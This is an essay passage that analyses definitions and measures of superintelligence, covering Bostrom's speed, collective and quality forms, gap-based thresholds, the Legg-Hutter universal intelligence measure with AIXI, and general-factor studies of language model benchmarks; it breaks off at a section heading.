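The date is there because better tools and education make people more capable, so a comparison with humans of no fixed date would become harder to pass over time. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building their own and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues assume that ten years would not be long enough to do this with the technology of 2010. This is probably right, but less safe than it sounds, because real researchers with far from perfect coordination got from 2010 technology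 to GPT-3 in ten years, although they had a whole chip industry improving their computers.

With a fixed date, the standard also falls further behind what living people can do as the years pass. If working out one protein's shape took an expert a year, 20,000 experts would finish 200,000 in a decade, whereas DeepMind released about 200 million AlphaFold predictions. The experts might have invented a faster method, and a prediction is less reliable than an experiment, but AlphaFold probably meets the standard in this one domain, as does any biologist who uses it. A system could therefore beat the experts of 2010 in many domains and still add little to what people with current tools can do.

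The demand for speed doesn't suit every task either. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, however well someone designs it.

### When human help stops helping

Genewein and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition: a system qualifies if it performs almost as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar, because people might keep improving an AI's results long after it had overtaken them. Genewein and colleagues prefer the 2010 comparison, partly because talk of obsolescence makes it easy to forget that people would still have to use the system to produce things they found worthwhile.

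Chess has the longest record of humans and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. The León events ended in 2002. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a web history of these contests, eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to any combination of humans and computers, including computers alone. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers, playing as ZackS, won the first, in a field that included grandmasters with computers.

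Kasparov, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The amateurs had been unusually good at deciding which positions their computers should examine more deeply. *AI in Chess* dates the end of this period to about 2014. If that is right, people could still improve on a computer's chess about seventeen years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match.

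Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use engines. The American Jon Edwards (2023), who won the thirty-second world championship, describes his new ideas and long-term manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed", and denies that the best computer simply won. He thinks engines still fall short when a position calls for long-term planning within a fixed structure. The championship results give him only limited support. Players drew 119 of the 136 games, one player's withdrawal decided most of the others, and two of the three remaining wins followed one-move blunders. Edwards himself stresses in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how difficult winning has become at the highest level.

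Winning seems to have become harder still. A post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reports that the thirty-third championship, which began in 2022, had 126 draws and no wins. A 2024 qualifying event had 136 draws and one win. The loser of that game blundered with a move that was not among an engine's top five, and would have done better to follow the engine.

These results could mean that machines have outgrown human help, or that the game leaves no room for improvement. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, two teams that both play almost perfectly will draw whatever their human members contribute, so a string of draws can't show which explanation is right. The same test would be more informative in medicine or engineering, where nobody is close to perfect performance.

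### Humans assisted by AI

OpenAI's definition also compares AI with humans who are assisted by AI. It appears in a set of policy ideas published in April 2026, which OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents as a starting point for discussion. The full document, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI systems that can outperform "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Grammatically, "they" could refer to the systems, but The Decoder takes it to mean the humans, which is surely what OpenAI intended.

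How hard this standard is to meet depends on which AI the humans have. If they have last year's models, a new system could pass, but the standard would get harder with every generation. If they may use the system being tested, it can hardly ever pass, because a person could copy its answers and tie. The definition must therefore mean help from a weaker AI, but it doesn't specify how much weaker. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a date.

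In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). But such discoveries could all come from a single science, so they would not show that AI surpasses humans across many fields. It is also hard to know what humans cannot do, since mathematicians have sometimes solved problems that had gone unsolved for centuries.

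In February 2026 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive, himself included. He did not mention executives who use AI, according to Jake Angelo's report (2026). Altman was predicting what superintelligence could do, not defining it, but his prediction implies a lower bar than OpenAI's April document, because a machine could be better than any unaided executive and still be worse than one with a good AI adviser.

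### Measuring the lead by gaps between people

"Greatly exceeds" is more definite when measured against the differences between people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, an ASI must outperform the best humans by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Matching the top experts at virtually everything is a separate, lower milestone.

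Chess ratings roughly illustrate this. If the median professional is rated 2500, Carlsen's record of 2882 is 382 points higher, and a chess superintelligence would need to exceed his record by twice that gap, for a rating of 2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646. Stockfish, at 3700, qualifies. If the median professional is rated 2400, the requirement rises to 3846 and Stockfish no longer qualifies.

The result depends on who counts as a median professional. The AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained professionally for the job, and takes the median of that group. It does not use the actual median because the standard would then depend on how large and selective each profession is.

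Most jobs have no equivalent of chess ratings, so the model uses standard deviations. One imagines an unlimited supply of people, as if from many parallel Earths, and asks what share of them the machine would outperform. The normal curve then converts that share into a number of standard deviations above the median, *s*. The requirement is

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median))

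and because the median is zero, *s*(ASI) is simply three times *s*(best human). The best of a thousand people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would have to be 9.3 above it. The best of a million is about 4.75 above, which puts the ASI at 14.3. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would be that good.

Such figures are hard to take literally, because the normal curve is unreliable so far from the average. Suppose men have an average height of 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm. Robert Wadlow, who grew to 272 cm because of a pituitary disorder, was nearly 14 standard deviations above that average, and the curve implies that only about one man in 10⁴³ would be so tall. He reached that height because his body worked differently from other people's, and a machine would differ from human experts far more than Wadlow did from other men.

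Measuring by gaps also gives odd results on tasks with a maximum score. In noughts and crosses, the best players are no better than the median, so twice the gap is zero and a perfect machine passes. But if the median typist copies 98% of words correctly and the best typist copies all of them, then on raw scores an ASI would have to copy 104%. Tasks like this have to count as exceptions, which "virtually all" allows.

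The philosopher David Chalmers chose a much larger gap in a 2010 paper on the singularity. He used "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which would be, say, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody could measure this margin, because a mouse can't draft contracts or play chess at all and so has no score to compare with a human's. The comparison suggests that an AI++ would do things people could not even attempt, as well as doing human jobs better. A machine could meet the AI Futures Project's standard and still fall far short of AI++.

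### How much room there is above humans

A required margin is useful only if machines could achieve it. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises an argument, attributed to Lawrence and another writer, that they may not be able to. The world is hard to predict because the number of possibilities grows rapidly the further ahead one looks, and small errors in one's picture of the present grow with time. On this argument, extra intelligence would bring little benefit past some point.

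Weather forecasting shows how severe this can be. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless after ten days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would keep the forecast useful for about twenty more days, because the error would need about ten more doublings to grow as large. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days.

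Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that they do not show that humans are near them. To judge how much room is left, he looks at how people become experts. On the account he favours, experts build up mental representations, stored patterns that let them see at once what a situation means. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was beneath them, in a basement he did not know about.

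People develop these patterns through practice with good feedback, which some jobs don't provide. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, who classed weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges among the professions that perform well. He put court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters find out quickly whether they were right and face the same task again the next day.

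The second group of professions may give machines the most room to outperform humans, but that depends on why the humans do badly. A parole officer may never hear what became of most of the people they assessed, while a machine could learn from the outcome of every case in the country. But parole officers may also do badly because the outcome depends on events after the prisoner's release, such as finding a job or meeting an old accomplice. In that case neither humans nor machines could predict very well, and a machine might easily beat the best human expert, but only by a small margin.

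Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, through better mental simulation and pattern recognition. This seems more convincing than the pessimistic view, because even a small advantage at each step becomes a large one over a long project. Suppose a project has 500 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A team that gets each step right 99% of the time and a machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but the team would complete fewer than 1% of such projects and the machine about 61%.

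The theoretical upper limit is very high. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on a scale that ends with AIXI, the ideal learning agent, which they describe as having greater general ability than any ASI and using data more efficiently. But no computer could run AIXI exactly, so the theory does not show how close a real machine could come to it.

### Speed and cost

Some definitions count speed towards the margin, and a few count cost. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a "superhuman coder", which DIGIT describes as able to do the best human engineer's coding tasks much faster and much more cheaply. The project's earlier definition of a superhuman AI researcher required the system to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. In its December 2025 model, the project dropped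 both multipliers and instead limited the share of the company's computing power that the system could use.

Bostrom treats speed as one possible form of superintelligence, but how much speed adds to a machine's measured lead depends on the task. Suppose a machine needs one minute to write a contract as good as the one a top lawyer writes in a week. If the test is the quality of a single contract, they tie. But in a week the machine could write about 10,000 contracts and submit the best, which may be much better than the lawyer's if the machine is good at judging contracts. A test that gives both sides the same amount of time therefore captures much of the benefit of speed without a separate rule.

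Cost is less suitable as part of the definition. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If cost counted towards the margin, a machine could become a superintelligence by getting cheaper, even if its answers got no better.

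A fair test still needs a budget, or the machine could win through unlimited spending. The cost of the human experts can set that budget. At $200,000 a year each, 20,000 experts working for ten years would cost $40 billion, so a machine that outdid them for $1 billion would cost one-fortieth as much.

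## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A machine could surpass people by thinking faster, by combining a large number of minds, or by thinking better. In his 2014 book, just after admitting that his definition of superintelligence was vague, Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. One system could have all three advantages, but they help with different problems.

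### Thinking faster

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as the person does. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, it would get through about 27 years of thought in a day and about four and a half years in a four-hour afternoon, which is roughly enough time for a thesis.

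Bostrom also imagines the mind watching a friend's teacup take several hours to fall, which is a slight exaggeration. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel to the mind like an hour and a quarter.

Faster thinking does not make the rest of the world any faster. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which people have far more time than those outside, and finds surprisingly few uses for it. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs that one can only partly speed up:

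overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the job that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose an apple breeder needs two years of thinking and ten years of waiting for trees to fruit. If only the thinking speeds up, by a factor of 10,000, then *p* is one sixth, *s* is 10,000, and the whole job gets only 1.2 times faster. The thinking now takes less than two hours, but the trees still take ten years. Work that is entirely thought, such as pure mathematics, has no such limit.

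Distance also delays communication between fast minds. Light needs about 0.019 seconds to travel from London to New York, which would feel like five hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to run on computers in the same building.

Comparing a processor's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons overestimates how fast machines think. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times, which is ten million times as often. Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) gives a lower ratio, saying that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that one tick is too short for any useful computation. On one common AI chip, even fetching data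 from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and a single thought requires an enormous number of such steps.

A model that writes 75 words a second is 30 times faster than someone speaking 150 words a minute, but its advantage shrinks if it needs more words to reach the same answer, so finished work is a better measure of speed than words per second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the laws of physics allow minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than ours.

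### Combining many minds

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology but a million times as many people. If at least one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's population of seven quadrillion would include at least 700,000 such geniuses.

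A participant in *Superintelligence 5*, the online reading group's session on this chapter, disputed the MegaEarth example. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and ancient Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Using four lists of important advances, the participant calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. On this view, a community can recognise and absorb only so many discoveries, so most of MegaEarth's geniuses would work unnoticed.

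Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One participant had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, required making some graphene, attaching a few wires and measuring it at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two perfect sheets with an insulating layer between them, wiring up the stack and destroying the surface it sat on. The participant doubted that science would progress as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in 1700.

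That last point seems to refute the claim that numbers make no difference, though the returns from adding people may well be poor. If discoveries grew only with the cube root of the population, MegaEarth, with a million times as many people as Earth, would be a hundred times as productive. That might still be enough to count as a superintelligence.

### Thinking better

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the concept is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. He suggests imagining one at least as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. An elephant's brain probably has more raw computing power than a human's, but elephants cannot make long-term plans or use complex language. He therefore attributes much of the difference to how our brains are built.

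Bostrom also compares us with people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but may be normal in most other ways. Similarly, there might be talents that no human has ever had. Yudkowsky suggested one such talent, a "codic cortex" that would perceive what a program does as effortlessly as we perceive a room. A programmer who had one would notice most bugs at a glance.

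Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is easier to quantify. Bostrom puts its capacity in humans at four or five items. Five items form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more, while twenty items form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. A mind that could consider twenty items at once might therefore see a pattern that depends on a dozen of them together. People can write things down, and an expert can pack a lot into a single item, but it is slow to notice that twelve facts fit together by reading notes one line at a time.

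A better idea can also save more time than any fixed increase in speed. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions. Someone who notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001 needs only one multiplication. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the number of additions, but the pairing method still takes one multiplication.

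### Which form suits which task

Bostrom expects speed to help most with long series of steps that must be done in order, and greater numbers to help most with work that people can divide up. Suppose each of the first two tasks below would take one person 1,000 days.

| Task | Mind 1,000 times faster | 1,000 people | Better mind at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calculations, each using the previous result | 1 day | 1,000 days | 1,000 days, or less with a shortcut |
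| Checking 1,000 unrelated contracts | 1 day | 1 day | up to 1,000 days |
| A problem that needs an idea no ordinary person would have | no solution | no solution | a solution |

The fast mind does at least as well as the group in every row, and *Superintelligence 5* suggests that this holds generally. Groups also lose time communicating. Their main advantage is that members know different things and approach problems differently, but a fast mind could imitate some of this by studying several subjects and trying several approaches in turn.

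Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two forms could not solve in practice. These would probably be problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody could solve or check them piece by piece. For example, Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

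### Direct and indirect reach

A superintelligence's direct reach is what it can do by itself. Its indirect reach also includes anything it could do by first building another form of superintelligence. For example, a fast mind that could not solve a physics problem might design a better mind that could.

Bostrom sees no definite ranking of the three forms by direct reach, since much depends on how fast, numerous or good the minds are. He considers their indirect reaches equal, because each form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

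Two of these steps look easy, because a quality superintelligence that ran as software could copy itself or design faster chips. The step from speed to quality is difficult, because a speed superintelligence might have no ideas that a human couldn't have. Bostrom puts present-day humans in the same class as the three forms only by supposing that we can eventually build some kind of superintelligence. Including a human mind that was merely faster would require a similar but stronger supposition, because that mind would have to build a *better* one.

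The supposition is plausible because it may be possible to build a better mind without understanding it, as evolution did when it produced human brains. A fast emulation could make altered copies of itself, perhaps with more neurons in one region, and keep the changes that improved their performance. It would only have to recognise the improvements. If the copies also ran at 10,000 times normal speed, each could have a twenty-year upbringing in under eighteen hours, and the emulation could test about 500 generations in a year, though doing so would be ethically dreadful.

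Equal indirect reach matters much less when there is a deadline. If an asteroid were going to hit in thirty days, a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would have about 820 years to think, while a vast population of ordinary minds would have only thirty days, which is probably too short to invent any other form. Bostrom's claim seems right about what the three forms could achieve eventually, but we can infer little from it about what each could do in its first year.

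### Companies and the scientific community

In 1998 Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he said, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

By 2009, Bostrom was writing in an Edge essay about how to increase collective human intelligence by creating more people, drawing more of them into productive work or giving them better tools for collaboration. His 2014 book goes further and treats networks and organisations as a possible route to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the reading group's session on that part of the book, lists the internet as a candidate.

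The definition changed in two ways to allow this. A collective superintelligence has to be a "system", which a company clearly is, whether or not it is an intellect. It also has to vastly outperform every *current* cognitive system, including current companies and scientific communities. The 1998 definition excluded these groups because they were the wrong kind of thing and were bad at some tasks. They still don't qualify under the 2014 definition, because they would have to vastly outperform themselves.

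Bostrom sets a high bar for collective superintelligence. Neither a better format for conferences nor a world population 50% larger would come close to meeting it. He uses the early twenty-first century as the baseline because groups have improved so much over time. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and he says one could regard humanity today as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time.

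A participant in *Superintelligence 5* found it strange to set different thresholds for different kinds of entity, because if something remarkable happens when an AI reaches a certain level, one would expect something similar when an organisation does. Another replied that Bostrom was really concerned with something outside humanity that could outperform all of humanity. Walmart and South Korea can each do more than any individual, but neither is about to get so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up.

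The reply explains the higher bar, and the term would be of little use in Bostrom's argument if it already applied to Walmart. But the three forms are still held to different standards. A mind that ran at 10,000 times human speed and never rested would do about 88 million hours of thinking a year. At 2,000 hours per employee, that is the work of about 44,000 people. The mind would qualify as a superintelligence, while the many companies that employ more people than that would not. The best defence of this result is that the fast mind could also do things no company can, such as completing 27 years of consecutive reasoning in a day.

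AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, acknowledges that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, because they can split huge jobs, such as designing a smartphone or running thousands of coffee shops, into parts small enough for one person. But it says that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

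Companies that use AI are harder to classify. One participant in *SRG 4* argued that people working with ever better AI could become superintelligent without limit, and another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Removing the people and measuring how much worse the system did could show who was right.

### Millions of copies

An AI that runs as millions of copies resembles a company in some ways and a single mind in others. Bostrom expects copies with a common goal to avoid much of the conflict that slows human groups down. He also imagines a billion copies regularly pooling their memories, so that each knows what the others learned in the past hour. New copies of a trained AI would start with its skills, so they wouldn't need the training a company gives each new accountant.

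Bostrom's two 1998 objections are weak when applied to such a system. Anyone could have a real-time conversation with it by talking to one copy, which would know nearly everything the others knew. This shared knowledge also makes it more natural to call the whole system an intellect.

A collective superintelligence should be compared with the whole scientific community. Suppose a million copies of an AI system each work as well and as fast as a typical human researcher, but around the clock. They would put in as many hours as about 4.4 million researchers, and the world has roughly nine million. The copies would be extremely useful, but they would not vastly outperform the scientific community. If each ran ten times faster, they would do nearly five times as much work as all human researchers combined, and the case for calling them a superintelligence would be much stronger.

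Adding workers does not always increase output in proportion. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* explains that a large accounting firm should complete more audits than one accountant, but that practical obstacles often keep output from rising as fast as the number of staff. It also says that groups can combine different skills to make things that no member could make alone. Identical copies would have less of this advantage unless they trained for different jobs.

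Copies of a system would also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time when they err independently, but only 60% of the time when they are copies that always give the same answer. A million copies of KataGo, the Go program that is vulnerable to encircling attacks, would probably all lose to the same attack.

The sensible approach is to test all the copies together as one system and compare them with the best existing groups. Comparing them with one person would be too easy a test, since a million ordinary workers could pass it on many tasks. Each copy would be general, unlike the programs in the narrow bundle, so the copies would not need a separate mechanism to connect chemistry with law. They would still have to do well at tasks that nobody can divide up, such as writing a great novel, which a million mediocre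 novelists might never do.

### Is quality only speed in disguise?

Vinge doubted in his 1993 essay that speed alone could produce a higher kind of mind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At 10,000 times normal speed, the dog would live through those years in about five weeks, and it would presumably still not know any algebra. Likewise, a human mind may never become a higher kind of mind just by running faster.

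The main objection to treating quality superintelligence as a separate kind comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules, and showed that one such machine can carry out any computation that any other can. A person with a pen and enough paper can follow the same rules, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle run it by hand and get the same answers. *Superintelligence 5* notes that Bostrom raises this point in an endnote, and asks whether a quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a very fast human.

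The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that we can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. On his view, dogs lack this ability, and there is no higher level above it. Another mind could have more speed and memory, but we can increase our own with computers. He can therefore answer Vinge that a dog's limits are not evidence about minds that are already universal explainers.

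The argument from computation has little practical force, because one person could not run a modern AI by hand in a lifetime. A language model that uses 100 billion numerical settings needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years. Writing down the settings, at a thousand to a page, would fill 100 million pages.

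People also make mistakes. One participant in the reading group had imitated a Turing machine in a class and thought even a massive team would struggle with it. Someone who errs once in a thousand steps has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting 10,000 steps right. Another participant pointed out that this difficulty is less fundamental, because people can design the work to tolerate errors. Doing every step three times and keeping the majority answer would raise the chance to about 97%, provided the mistakes were independent.

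A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who spent thousands of years working out a model's reply in Hungarian would have written a Hungarian sentence without learning the language. They would also have needed the program before they could start. A participant imagined giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey, which might want unlimited bananas but wouldn't know how to program the machine to get them. People are in a similar position with problems that nobody has found a method for solving.

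This last reply is weaker against Deutsch, because he is talking about understanding, not following rules. He could say that people would eventually find the method. He may be right, but superintelligence is defined by performance, and an explanation that humans could reach in a million years doesn't improve their performance this century. Deutsch also suggests that people could make up the difference by adding speed and memory. But people who added enough to keep pace with a superintelligence would themselves be superintelligent by today's standards.

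Deutsch's view therefore challenges the distinction between speed and quality more than it challenges superintelligence itself. Similarly, quality superintelligence requires that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but not that it can grow without limit, so it isn't undermined when Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, calls limitless growth an unsupported assumption.

Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it. A participant in the reading group thought it more likely that philosophers had lacked the right tools, such as statistics and evolutionary psychology. A quality superintelligence could help settle the question by solving an old philosophical problem and then trying to teach us the solution. If patient students came to understand why the solution was true, that would support Deutsch's view, although the machine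 would still have found something people had missed for more than two thousand years.

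## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

The phrase "far more intelligent than humans" may not mean anything definite without a single scale for measuring intelligence. A bat can find a moth in the dark by listening for echoes, which no person can do, but it can't add two numbers, and it isn't obvious what scale could measure both abilities. Comparisons between superintelligence and humans often suggest that such a scale exists. Chalmers put a superintelligence at least as far above us as we are above mice, and Bostrom made a similar comparison using chimpanzees.

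### A formula for universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to build such a scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
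| π | the agent, described by how it picks its next action after any history of observations and rewards |
| μ | an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| *E* | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| *V*(μ, π) | the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| *K*(μ) | the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
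| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then gives 58, but is needlessly complicated. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make such judgements well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Favouring simple environments is a large assumption, because nothing in the informal definition makes success in them more important.

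Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess engine's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
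| Buttons pay in turn | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 15 | 1/32,768 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.00003** | **0.1375** |

The learner scores 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.8 = 0.1375, about 4,500 times as much as the chess engine. The real rules of chess would take far more than 15 bits to describe, so perfect play would count for even less. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

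Law and medicine are each far more complicated than chess, so a machine's performance in either would hardly affect its score under Legg and Hutter's formula. Legg and Hutter accept that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. If so, the scale has little to do with the abilities in Bostrom's definition.

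### The agent at the top of the scale

AIXI, the ideal learning agent, has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure because it maximises the same average that the measure calculates. It begins by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

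No computer can run AIXI. Calculating an environment's complexity would mean finding the shortest program that describes it, and some of the shorter candidates run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter say that even if someone supplied all the complexities, working through every possible future would be infeasible. The measure itself has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it can be computed only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

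AIXI is also best only on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's driving system already knows a good deal about them. Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but that would not make the ride with AIXI any safer.

### The choice of reference machine

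An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

In the three-environment example, a small change to the reference machine reverses the ranking. Suppose the new machine simulates chess when its program is the single digit 0. If a program starts with 1, the machine removes the 1 and runs the rest as the old machine would, so it can still run everything the old machine could. But chess now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the two button games are one bit more complex than before. The chess engine's score rises to 0.5, and the learner's falls to about 0.07.

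Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the problem extends to the top of the scale. Any behaviour that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if AIXI and the examiner use different reference machines.

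Their proof gives AIXI a kind of dogma by choosing a machine that makes one environment very probable. In that environment, AIXI never receives another reward if it departs from some prescribed behaviour. AIXI therefore sticks to that behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from it, and never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the task is to predict a series of binary digits and the prescribed behaviour gets only every third one right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

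Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but no accepted rule excludes them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the equations had no solution. A rule could require a short translation program to and from some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. The Legg-Hutter scale is therefore exact only after someone has chosen a machine, which is much like an examiner deciding how many marks each question is worth.

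### Test scores that rise together

Psychologists have looked for a single scale of intelligence in people's test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. If the scores on ten tests were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only about 10%.

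AI systems show an even stronger pattern. Krakauer treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and two kinds of mathematics, one factor explained 90% of the variation. He also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 66% across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

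Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on a coding test, and 30 and 20 on a history test. Two models from 2025 score 80 and 90 on coding, and 90 and 80 on history. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at history, but across all four models the correlation between the two tests is 0.95 because scores on both tests rose between 2023 and 2025.

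Progress over time can't be the whole explanation, because Krakauer also looked at shorter periods. One factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The share may have fallen because models trained to reason at length had begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish that. His data end in December 2025.

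Kearns (2026) offers another explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If Kearns is right, the factor mostly reflects how much developers scaled up each model, and no equivalent design choice explains differences between people.

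### From differences between people to machines

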